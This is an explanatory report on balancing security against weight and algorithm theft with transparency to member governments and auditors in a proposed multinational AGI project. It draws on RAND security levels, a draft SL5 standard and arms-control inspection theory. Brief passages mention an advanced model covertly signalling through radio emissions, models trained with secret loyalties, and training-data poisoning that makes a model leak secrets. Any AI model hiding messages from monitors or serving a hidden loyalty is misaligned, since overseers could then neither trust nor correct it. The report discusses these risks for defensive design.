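# Security against weight theft and transparency to overseers in a joint AI project

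## The joint project, its secrets and its overseers

A joint project is an AI development project that several national governments sponsor and oversee together. It would build models at or near the limit of what anyone can build, which only a handful of companies do now, most of them American or Chinese. The project would have to keep its models out of the hands of foreign intelligence services. It would also have to let the sponsoring governments, their appointed auditors and their citizens check what goes on inside. Sealed networks, vetted staff and limits on who has access to information all help protect against spies, but they also make those checks harder.

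### What a joint project would look like

The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It includes a draft treaty. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan's structure is based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Nine states would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

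Votes would be allocated in proportion to shares. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). One or more existing companies would develop the models under contract. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The plan calls for very strong information security and, if the technique proves workable, for encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the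 author reports growing hesitation about whether such a project is desirable at all.

Other plans leave out the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have their own researchers, data and computing, but not enough to stay at the frontier. Its starting point is that a state that runs its economy on foreign models can lose them overnight. The US government showed this risk in June 2026, when it made Anthropic cut off all foreign access to its two most advanced models, as *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to one of them to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later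 lifted the restriction.

The bridge powers would concentrate their best people in a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states. Member governments would oversee an appointed leadership with "operational autonomy", and the partners would regularly share research findings. The memo is much vaguer about security than Forethought's plan, though it warns that renting foreign computing leaves data and algorithms without guarantees. The two designs also raise different worries about oversight. In Forethought's version, the smaller founders would mostly be watching the United States. In the bridge-power version, no member dominates, but most would host no core facility and know only what the leadership and the host states chose to show them.

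Some designs are intermediate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a public-private partnership in which the United States leads and its allies take part. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht sketches a government-funded project of middle powers but concedes that sceptics may read the sketch as proof that such a project could never work.

No joint project is yet running. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, observed that no international organisation operated a frontier AGI effort and that, as far as outsiders knew, no national government did either. The nearest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the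 French presidency's announcement, it will pool public computing and private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. Whether EFAI is a joint project in the full sense will depend on how closely the seven sponsoring governments oversee it. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries agreed in July 2026 to establish, as an organisation for cooperation and governance. It has no mandate to build models, so it is not a joint project in this sense.

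### Five kinds of secret

A project of this sort would hold secrets of very different shapes, and the people who want them differ too.

**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying for the training, which Abecassis and colleagues expect to cost about $6.6 billion for a leading run in 2028. The obvious suspect is a state outside the project with enough chips to run the copy. A thief can also train the copy further to remove its safeguards. Forethought's draft treaty therefore counts a model as secure only if nobody can steal it, even through a state-level cyberattack, and nobody can realistically turn it into an unsafe one. Forethought is also wary of the project's own members, and proposes dividing the weights because the United States might take full control once AGI exists.

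**Algorithmic insights** are the techniques and know-how for building better models. Many are short enough to remember, so an engineer can take one out of the building without copying a file. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely on trade secrets rather than patents to avoid revealing crucial technical information. An insight loses its value as knowledge of it spreads. Rival developers with enough chips to train their own model want these insights, and some of those developers will be companies based in member states. The contractor that builds the model may itself be a rival if it sells other products.

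Most training data is public text from the internet. The expensive part is material that experts have labelled or annotated. The bridge-power memo proposes that members share the cost of producing this material, then add their national datasets and whatever data their companies will lend. The project would then hold other people's secrets, and a leak of patient records, for example, would harm the health service that had lent them even if the model itself stayed safe. Rival developers would want the expert labels, the lenders' competitors would want the industrial data, and intelligence services would want anything about identifiable people.

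**Security arrangements** include the network layout, the vetting rules and the list of unfixed vulnerabilities. They have no commercial value, but a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee wants them because they show how to reach the project's other secrets.

The remaining secrets concern **internal decisions**: test results and what the leadership did about them, deployment plans, the values that developers are to train into the model, and who overruled whom. A rival state would very much like to know how far ahead the project is and whether it plans to pause. So would a newspaper, or a member government that was not present when the decisions were made. The people keeping these secrets may have more to fear from their overseers than from spies, and they can always cite the risk of espionage as their reason for withholding information.

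### Who wants to check, and what

*Member governments* have the strongest claim to see inside the project, but they do not have equal means of doing so. The host state, where the main facilities stand, has police, courts and legislation. Bostrom, who proposes leaving AGI to widely owned companies instead, says a host government could, for example, block a line of development at such a company, forbid a deployment or require procedures against espionage. The other members would have their votes and whatever access the founding agreement gives them. Forethought would give a board seat to every country with more than 1 percent of the investment, but its list of major decisions does not include inspectors' access. Unless members interpret the item on enforcing the project's agreements as covering that access, the United States could decide with its own majority who may see what.

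Member governments also have intelligence services. A delegate who reads a file as an overseer may pass it to a ministry that wants the technique for a national laboratory. According to Forethought, one drawback of an international project compared with a purely American one is that involving more actors could make information security harder.

*Auditors* are outside experts who check on someone else's behalf. They can interpret a training run where a minister cannot, so they need deeper access, and they take what they learn to their next job. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and for assessment by outside experts with "sufficient access". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the signatories want states to consider a new international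 body to verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The main difficulty is that access sufficient to assess a model's risks may also be sufficient to copy what makes the model good.

*Publics*, and the legislatures that act for them, cannot keep the project's secrets, so every foreign intelligence service learns whatever they learn on the same day. Some people with an interest in the answers live outside the member states. Under Forethought's plan, non-member countries that agree not to train frontier models would get a small share of the equity and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These countries would have no seat from which to check whether the project keeps that promise.

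What these audiences want to know comes down to five claims that the project would make about itself:

- **How much computing it used, and for what.** Developers measure training in operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. Forethought's draft treaty requires members to seek approval before they train any model of their own with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. It also requires them to accept checks that the training does not give the model the ability to automate AI research. Members would have good reason to ask the same of the project: a quantity and a purpose. The purpose is much harder to establish.
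- **Whether the deployed model is the one that was tested.** A developer can retrain a model the day after it passes, or put a different one into service under the same name. The testing that the 21 countries call for protects nobody unless someone can tie the result to the model in use.
- **Whether the model has a secret loyalty**, meaning a hidden disposition, trained into it, to serve a particular person or group. Forethought's draft would have the members set constraints that prevent loyalty to "any single country or any single person". A rule of that kind needs some means of finding out whether the developers kept it, and the possibility that they did not is one of the main arguments for openness.
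- **Whether the security works.** Members who have put money and data into the project depend on protection they did not build. For the most capable attackers the usual yardstick is Security Level 5, protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the strongest states. The best evidence on this point is a candid list of weaknesses, which no security chief wants to circulate.
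- **Who gives the orders.** On paper the board decides. In practice an instruction might come from the contractor's chief executive or from an agency of the host state, and the minutes of the board would not show it.

### One log, two readers

Suppose the project has promised its members to keep a certain training run below 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and afterwards hands over a log listing 100,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). An overseer can multiply the three numbers to get about 4.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and report that, if the log is honest, the run used less than half of what the members allowed. The log's entries on data and on which skills the staff measured during the run also help show what the run was for.

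A spy reading the same pages would look for the settings at each stage, the mixture of data, the points at which training went wrong and the changes that fixed it. These algorithmic insights can save a rival months of failed attempts. If the project blacked them out, the overseer could still work out the size of the run but would lose most of the evidence about its purpose, and a rival would still learn how large a run the project needed.

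### What each failure would cost

Theft of the weights would defeat the main purpose of a joint project. Forethought wants the members to be far enough ahead of everyone else that they can slow down, even for a few months, at the most dangerous stage of development. A rival that copied the weights would close that gap in a day, and the members could not get the copy back. The rival would also not be bound by the members' agreement. Forethought specifically fears that non-members would steal the model and use it to build more advanced systems unsafely. Because the members would have given up their own unapproved frontier training to join, they could end up in a weaker position against the thief than if each had kept a separate programme.

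Excessive secrecy can cause harm that few people can see. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. The leaders of an AGI project might control more than a weapon. In a note on AGI and world government, Forethought argues that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Bostrom adds that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and military force, which would make a coup easier. Secrecy can be dangerous even if the leaders don't seek power, because outsiders can't tell whether a team passed a safety test or skipped it to keep to its schedule.

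Forethought's safeguards against a takeover all depend on what the founders know. A kill switch is useful only to a government that has noticed something worth stopping. Six founders who receive a request to unlock the weights have to judge what the model will do once it is running. If the United States meant to seize the data centres after AGI arrived, the other eight founders would first have to learn that it had arrived.

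## What protection against state espionage requires

Security Level 5 is the highest level on a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry about how attackers could steal a model's weights. They focused on weights partly because a stolen copy is very useful to a thief. They also judged weights easier to protect than many of a developer's other secrets, since the files are very large and most people who work with a model never need to read all of its weights.

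Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
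| 3 | Criminal groups; dishonest insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | State agencies on routine operations | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. Level 5 covers the handful of operations they care about most, and a joint project with a lead in AI would be an obvious target for one. RAND says a system at a lower level "can likely thwart" its attacker, but it is more cautious about level 5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attempts.

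### The draft standard of March 2026

RAND's levels describe what protection should achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers a first version of the detail people need to design a building or order chips. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with about 100 specialists from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch the protection on within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare.

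The draft assumes the attacker in the last row of the table, who has infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. It is meant mainly for a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research without people. Besides the weights, the draft calls for protecting research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could use to copy the model's behaviour. Many overseers would also want to see those outputs.

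All the work takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It may join several buildings, including remote offices, over links that pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. Because of the air gap, an overseer such as a ministry in another capital cannot log in, follow a training run live or query the model from its own computers. Someone inside has to decide what to release and physically carry it out of the site. A member government could have its own terminal in a remote office on the network, but only in a room that meets the same building and staffing rules as the main site.

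Inside the network, the weights stay in weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that do all the work requiring direct access to the weights. That work includes training, running the model, retraining it for particular tasks, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the numbers inside a model do). Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. The signature lets a chip reject any program altered since the test. The draft also forbids interactive coding there, so nobody can type a command, look at the result and try another.

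These rules make an overseer's job much harder. The search for a secret loyalty is exploratory, so an examiner notices something odd inside the model, changes the test and looks again. Under the draft, each new program needs another round of testing and signing. If the project's own staff handle this, they see every test before it runs and can delay the awkward ones. But the rules would also give overseers useful records. The list of signed programs shows what staff have approved to run on the weights, and the draft calls for logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. If the members could read both, it would be harder for a faction to retrain the model secretly.

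Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Large transfers between them travel on encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. That is a serious problem for Forethought's plan to split the computing capacity equally between the United States and the other founders. The two halves could hold separate models, or copies of the same one, but they might be unable to train a model together. If the largest training run must happen in one place, one host state will have physical control over it.

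### The bandwidth cap

The draft also plans for an attacker who has defeated the software defences undetected. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second, whatever the software does. The right limit depends on the size of the model, and the draft does not yet give a figure. The sizes and speeds below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) and each takes up one byte, so the weights fill 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1 terabyte. If outgoing data is capped at 1 megabyte (10<sup>6</sup> bytes) per second, copying out the whole file takes 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or 11.6 days. A thief who used the full channel for that long would block all legitimate traffic, and somebody would probably notice. A more careful thief might use only 1 percent of the channel, or 10 kilobytes per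 second. The theft would then take 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or 3.2 years, and by then the model would be badly out of date. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, would halve these times, while lowering the cap to a tenth would multiply them by ten.

A 100-page report of 300 kilobytes is about a three-millionth of the size of the weights, and it leaves in 0.3 seconds through the full channel or 30 seconds through 1 percent of it. One page of that report, at 3 kilobytes, can carry an algorithmic insight, and any cap that lets useful work out will also let out a page. The draft acknowledges the underlying assumption that the weights are much larger than anything that needs to cross the boundary.

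The same arithmetic mostly favors overseers, because a test result, a count of training operations or the minutes of a decision would use almost none of the channel's capacity. Bulk evidence is harder to send out. An auditor who wanted to study how a disposition developed might ask for 50 saved copies of the model from different stages of training. At 1 terabyte each, they would take about 19 months to send at the channel's full speed, and each would be a model that someone could steal. The auditor would therefore have to examine them inside the enclave, under the rules on signed code.

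One way to save bandwidth that Thiergart and colleagues suggest is to strip out a model's "thinking tokens", the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer, so that only the answer leaves the enclave. The draft gives this as an example, not a requirement, but it would deprive overseers of some of the most useful evidence they could have. A model with a secret loyalty might reason about whom a recommendation would benefit and then give one that looks harmless, and anyone outside the enclave would see only the recommendation.

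The main reason to withhold this reasoning text from overseers is that rivals can learn from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute part of the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to distillation from reasoning models, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A project could keep the text in the enclave and let overseers read it there, but it would then have to admit them to the enclave. Bandwidth is a weaker reason to withhold the text. If the reasoning behind one answer runs to 7,000 words, or about 40 kilobytes, a sample of 1,000 answers comes to 40 megabytes and takes 40 seconds to transfer out at the assumed cap.

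### People, buildings and test questions

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access up to the custodians who handle the weights. Everyone fills in a background questionnaire modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, vetters also interview candidates and their referees. They repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on their later employment.

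A joint project would have to rewrite some of this, because colleagues from other member states would themselves be foreign contacts. The draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether any private organisation can vet people well enough to stop a level 5 attacker without government help. Governments have stronger powers of investigation, but if the host state's security agency did the vetting, it would also decide which inspectors the other members could send.

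Only custodians may enter the protected zones unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including visiting suppliers and staff one level below custodians, must have a custodian with them throughout, and the project logs everything they do. An inspector admitted on these terms would never speak to a researcher alone, and the project would know what the inspector had looked at.

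The two-person rule also applies to critical operations on the weights, where it helps overseers because no executive or engineer could copy or retrain the model alone. The rule fails if both people belong to the same faction. For that reason, the US government catalogue of security controls that the draft builds on suggests rotating the duty. A joint project could go further and require the two people to come from different member states.

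The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. They have unbroken walls, soundproofing, radio shielding and entrances with two interlocking doors, and they normally have no windows. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a spy can read, and Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying them. The machines that process the weights therefore sit in racks with their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, so an inspector leaves with only the notes the project allows and has no independent recording if the project later disputes what happened.

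Screening incoming data also affects overseers. All data from outside, including prompts and test questions, must wait in a separate area while software checks it for attacks on the model. Staff then review some or all of what the software flags. Auditors usually want to keep their questions secret so that a developer cannot prepare the model for them. But they also test a model by trying to talk it out of its rules, which is what the software has to look for. The harder an auditor's questions were, the more likely the project's staff would be to read them first or block them. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to detect such attacks reliably, so the project would block some of the auditor's questions and might still let a spy's through.

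The draft also requires AI chips to keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, refuse unsigned programs and provide attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program it is running. Attestation could be useful to overseers, but current chips fall short of these requirements, and their makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in the field what most needed doing. Protected areas in processors came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

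Member governments would also want to know whether this protection works. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a building meets the standard. The draft raises the question of how much assurance this gives compared with government certification. Methods for outside auditors are also unsettled, and they came seventh in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells such audits.

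A narrower design might be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 buildings that only run finished models. Data diodes, links that physically carry data in one direction only, connect their separate parts. The designers keep features to a minimum so they can prove mathematically that the critical components behave as specified. RAND believes developers could build such centres now with proven technology. The centres would have little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response. Fixed software would help an overseer confirm that the model in use is still the one that passed its tests, but it would make new tests hard to add later. The centre would also hold no evidence about how the developers had trained the model.

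### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out to extend RAND's work on weights to algorithmic insights, drawing on 20 experts and a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. These insights are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals a training method, rather than the weights of one model, can use it to improve every model they build afterwards.

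The value of an insight has little to do with its size. The study's example is the attention mechanism, which underlies the design of most current language models and could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers and off staff laptops, but insights are also in code, chat messages, slides, whiteboards and the memories of staff, who go home each day and sometimes change jobs.

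The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get in. Of these, 38 come from the earlier work on weights and six are new:

- drawing information out of someone in conversation;
- learning it from former employees;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- surveillance from outside the building;
- surveillance from inside the building;
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away.

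The experts worried most about human sources. They also thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These are the judgements of a small group, not measured rates of theft, but they suggest that a project could implement everything in the draft standard and still lose its methods through its staff.

The five levels of protection for insights build on those for weights. The first two consist largely of ordinary good practice, and at level 2 teams start sharing sensitive research only with people who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments (subsets of secrets open only to people approved for them), software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff, and a ban on personal devices. At level 4, staff must get approval for foreign travel, disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, submit publications for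 review and pass through searches on the way out.

Some level 4 measures would interfere with an audit. In a canary trap, security staff plant slightly different false versions of a training recipe or an internal document, so that a leaked copy reveals who leaked it. An overseer who received one of these versions would be checking the project against false details. Working copies of sensitive data also expire automatically, which could destroy material an auditor needed a year later. Other measures help auditors, such as writing access logs to media that nobody can erase or overwrite.

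At level 5, staff work on insights only at approved sites and never remotely. They face travel restrictions, including bans for some jobs and destinations, and may have to live on or next to the site. Anyone assigned to one of the most sensitive compartments works in no other. RAND explains that on-site living limits opportunities for "unsupervised contact". Limiting such contact would keep foreign recruiters away, but an engineer who wanted to warn a member government or a journalist would need the same kind of contact.

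The study describes a fictional researcher who needs to know how a training recipe depends on the data. At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, she gets a summary that leaves out the techniques, through a channel that security staff monitor. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Two people write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it reaches her on a removable disk. An overseer treated the same way would be relying on a summary by the people under scrutiny and could not compare it with the original.

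The level 5 rule on clearances is the hardest to reconcile with a joint project. It limits access to people within "a single national clearance regime", such as cleared Americans, and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were writing about companies, and they describe what each level would require without recommending any. But if Forethought's project applied the rule with US clearances, eight of its nine founders would have no routine access to the methods they were paying for. The members could create a common clearance, which would be easier for the five that already share intelligence, but they would then all depend on the member with the weakest vetting. They could also protect insights at a lower level than weights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept an organisation might reasonably do.

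The experts agreed about the basic measures but not the expensive ones. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The experts also disagreed sharply over measures that would slow research, hinder collaboration or change an organisation's culture. Both sides largely accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive and disruptive, but they differed over whether protecting a particular organisation's insights justified so much disruption. A joint project would also have to weigh the loss of outside scrutiny.

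### How secure developers are now

The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 indicates that developers are far from level 5. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irretrievably. Gekker and colleagues conclude that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone. Two incidents in October 2026 involved far fewer resources.

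On 9 October, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the Justice Department's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device plugged into the back of a television on about 30 September and concluded that it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the aim was to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The charge is unproven, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgement. If the allegation is true, a bandwidth cap could not have protected those conversations, and neither could soundproof walls, because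 the microphone was inside the room.

Later that month Cathedral, a security startup, reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software (Abdullahi 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Sales, personnel and IT systems were among those within reach, and Anthropic confirmed limited access (Chowdhary 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic said that nobody reached model weights or source code, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day (AiSeek 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*).

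The most valuable files appear to have been safe, but according to AiSeek, the agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal chat messages. Insights can leak through such notes and messages, and pay records could help a foreign service work out whom to bribe. Member governments in a joint project would have the same weakness, because each would keep the reports it received on its own office systems, running software from its own suppliers. A spy who wanted those reports could target the least protected ministry.

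## When inspection reveals more than it assures

The training log that is useful to both an auditor and a spy is an example of a problem older than AI. Information that proves a state is keeping its promises can also help whoever receives it to harm that state. Political scientists call this the transparency–security trade-off, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) give the formal account of it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to hold back, yet such agreements are rare. The common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Since a state can prove that it isn't cheating by allowing inspections, Coe and Vaynman ask what makes inspections dangerous for the state being inspected.

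### The least inspection that deters cheating

In their model, two states repeatedly divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. One of them, called the builder here, could secretly acquire new weapons. The other, the monitor, can offer the builder a larger share for holding back. It can also respond with something costly to both, such as sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors. Time passes in short periods, and the outcome depends on these quantities:

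- **τ** is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt to build weapons that has not yet succeeded.
- **λ** is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period. Success is public, because the builder wants to bargain with its new weapons.
- **k** is what an attempt costs the builder per period.
- **δ**, the discount factor, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period.
- **W** is all that the builder can expect from then on once it is armed, and **V** is what it can expect if the monitor catches and punishes it.
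- **S**, the surplus, is what the two sides together gain from a deal, compared with the outcome under punishment.

The builder will keep to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from it, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what the builder risks. The monitor can offer at most S as a reward for compliance, since any more would leave the monitor worse off than with no deal. The builder loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, or if it fails and the monitor detects it.

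Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1 per period and δ is 0.9, so its total discounted value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without a deal, the two sides fight, leaving the monitor with 6 and the builder with 3. The fighting destroys the remaining 1, the surplus a deal would save. A builder that armed itself first could expect 6.5, so W − V is 3.5. Let k be 0.1 and λ be 0.2. The right side is then −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.53, and the left side is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so τ must be at least about 0.49. If better technology raises λ to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the minimum τ rises to about 0.69.

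Sometimes spies and satellites can provide the minimum transparency a deal needs by themselves. Coe and Vaynman call a deal that relies on them "closed" and one that needs the builder's cooperation "open". They also prove that if inspectors learned nothing of military value, some level of inspection short of perfect would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

The proof assumes that periods are short enough for the monitor to react before much has happened. In the example, once λ passes about 0.32, even certain detection does not deter the builder. In a joint project, a secret training run takes weeks or months, so overseers have time to find it and respond. But someone who copies the weights has already succeeded by the time overseers detect the theft, so only security can prevent it.

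### The most inspection that is safe

Inspectors looking for banned missiles on a military base also see its guards, its radar and the state of its other weapons. That knowledge improves the monitor's prospects in a fight. Let M be what the monitor could expect from a conflict that it started while the builder was open to inspection. A deal has to give the monitor at least M, or the monitor will do better by exploiting what it has learned. The deal also has to give the builder at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. These two amounts cannot add up to more than there is to divide:

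M + [λW + (1 − λ)V − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here V is 3, the builder's payoff without a deal. With λ at 0.2, the bracketed part is 1.3 + 2.4 − 0.11 = 3.59, so M can be at most 6.41. The monitor could already expect 6 from a fight, so inspectors can safely learn things worth about 0.41 to their government.

How much inspection this allows depends on how quickly secrets leak. Suppose M rises in proportion to τ, the builder loses what the monitor gains, and full inspection, which makes detection certain, would add 0.5 to M. The ceiling on τ, above which the monitor would attack, is then 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. The floor, below which the builder would cheat, rises slightly from 0.49 to 0.56, because a stronger monitor has to keep more for itself and has less to reward the builder with. Any level in between supports a deal. If full inspection would add 1 instead, the ceiling falls to 0.41, below even the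 original floor, and no deal exists.

### The inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and created a commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons and to have suspended its programmes by 1996.

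Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein blocked inspections mainly because they endangered his life and regime. The United States was covertly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit would also show how his guards protected him. The Special Security Organization, which hid the weapons programmes, also ran his personal security. Most of the obstruction took place at sites like these.

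He had good reason to worry. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed installing equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. Washington reportedly passed the parts about weapons to UNSCOM and kept the rest. Press reports at the time linked intelligence gained through UNSCOM to the choice of targets for the December 1998 air strikes.

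Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a Washington Post report of a separate operation that went further. American technicians who maintained the link for UNSCOM's surveillance cameras hid antennas in it to listen to Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about this. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, also claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996, although CBS News notes that he did not prove everything he alleged.

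UNSCOM had no intelligence section of its own. According to Time, its head said that at least 40 countries besides the United States had contributed to its work, and Russia sent a senior KGB officer. A joint project that borrowed inspectors and equipment from member governments would be open to the same abuse by any of them. In 1999, a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible.

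Coe and Vaynman even claim that without the trade-off, the United States could have confirmed that Iraq was complying, and the war would not have happened. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains Iraq's behaviour differently. Iraq's leaders expected that neither further admissions nor continued denial would end the sanctions, and they struggled to control their own subordinates. If so, safer inspections alone might not have prevented the war, because Iraq also needed to believe that honesty would be rewarded. In the model's terms, Iraq expected to receive none of S.

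### Warships, missiles and a factory gate

Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited the size, total tonnage and guns of their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, in a dockyard that spies and journalists could watch, and was easy to tell from a cargo ship. Armies and air forces were harder to limit. Conscription could fill an army quickly and an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so any agreement needed inspectors.

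Britain refused to admit inspectors. In 1932 its Admiralty warned that they might discover how far stocks of war material had dwindled. Ministers were worried about France's reaction as well as that of enemies. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and they feared that France would stop relying on that promise if it learned how low the stocks were. Members of a joint project could have the same reason to hide poor security from their partners.

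Coe and Vaynman believe that intrusive inspections could have verified limits on armies, since Allied officials thought their supervision of Germany in the early 1920s had worked. Keiger (2006) judges that supervision much less favourably. He compares it with UNSCOM and finds that both sets of inspectors lacked independent intelligence, met defiance and lasted barely seven years. On his account, British objections were not the only obstacle to a wider agreement.

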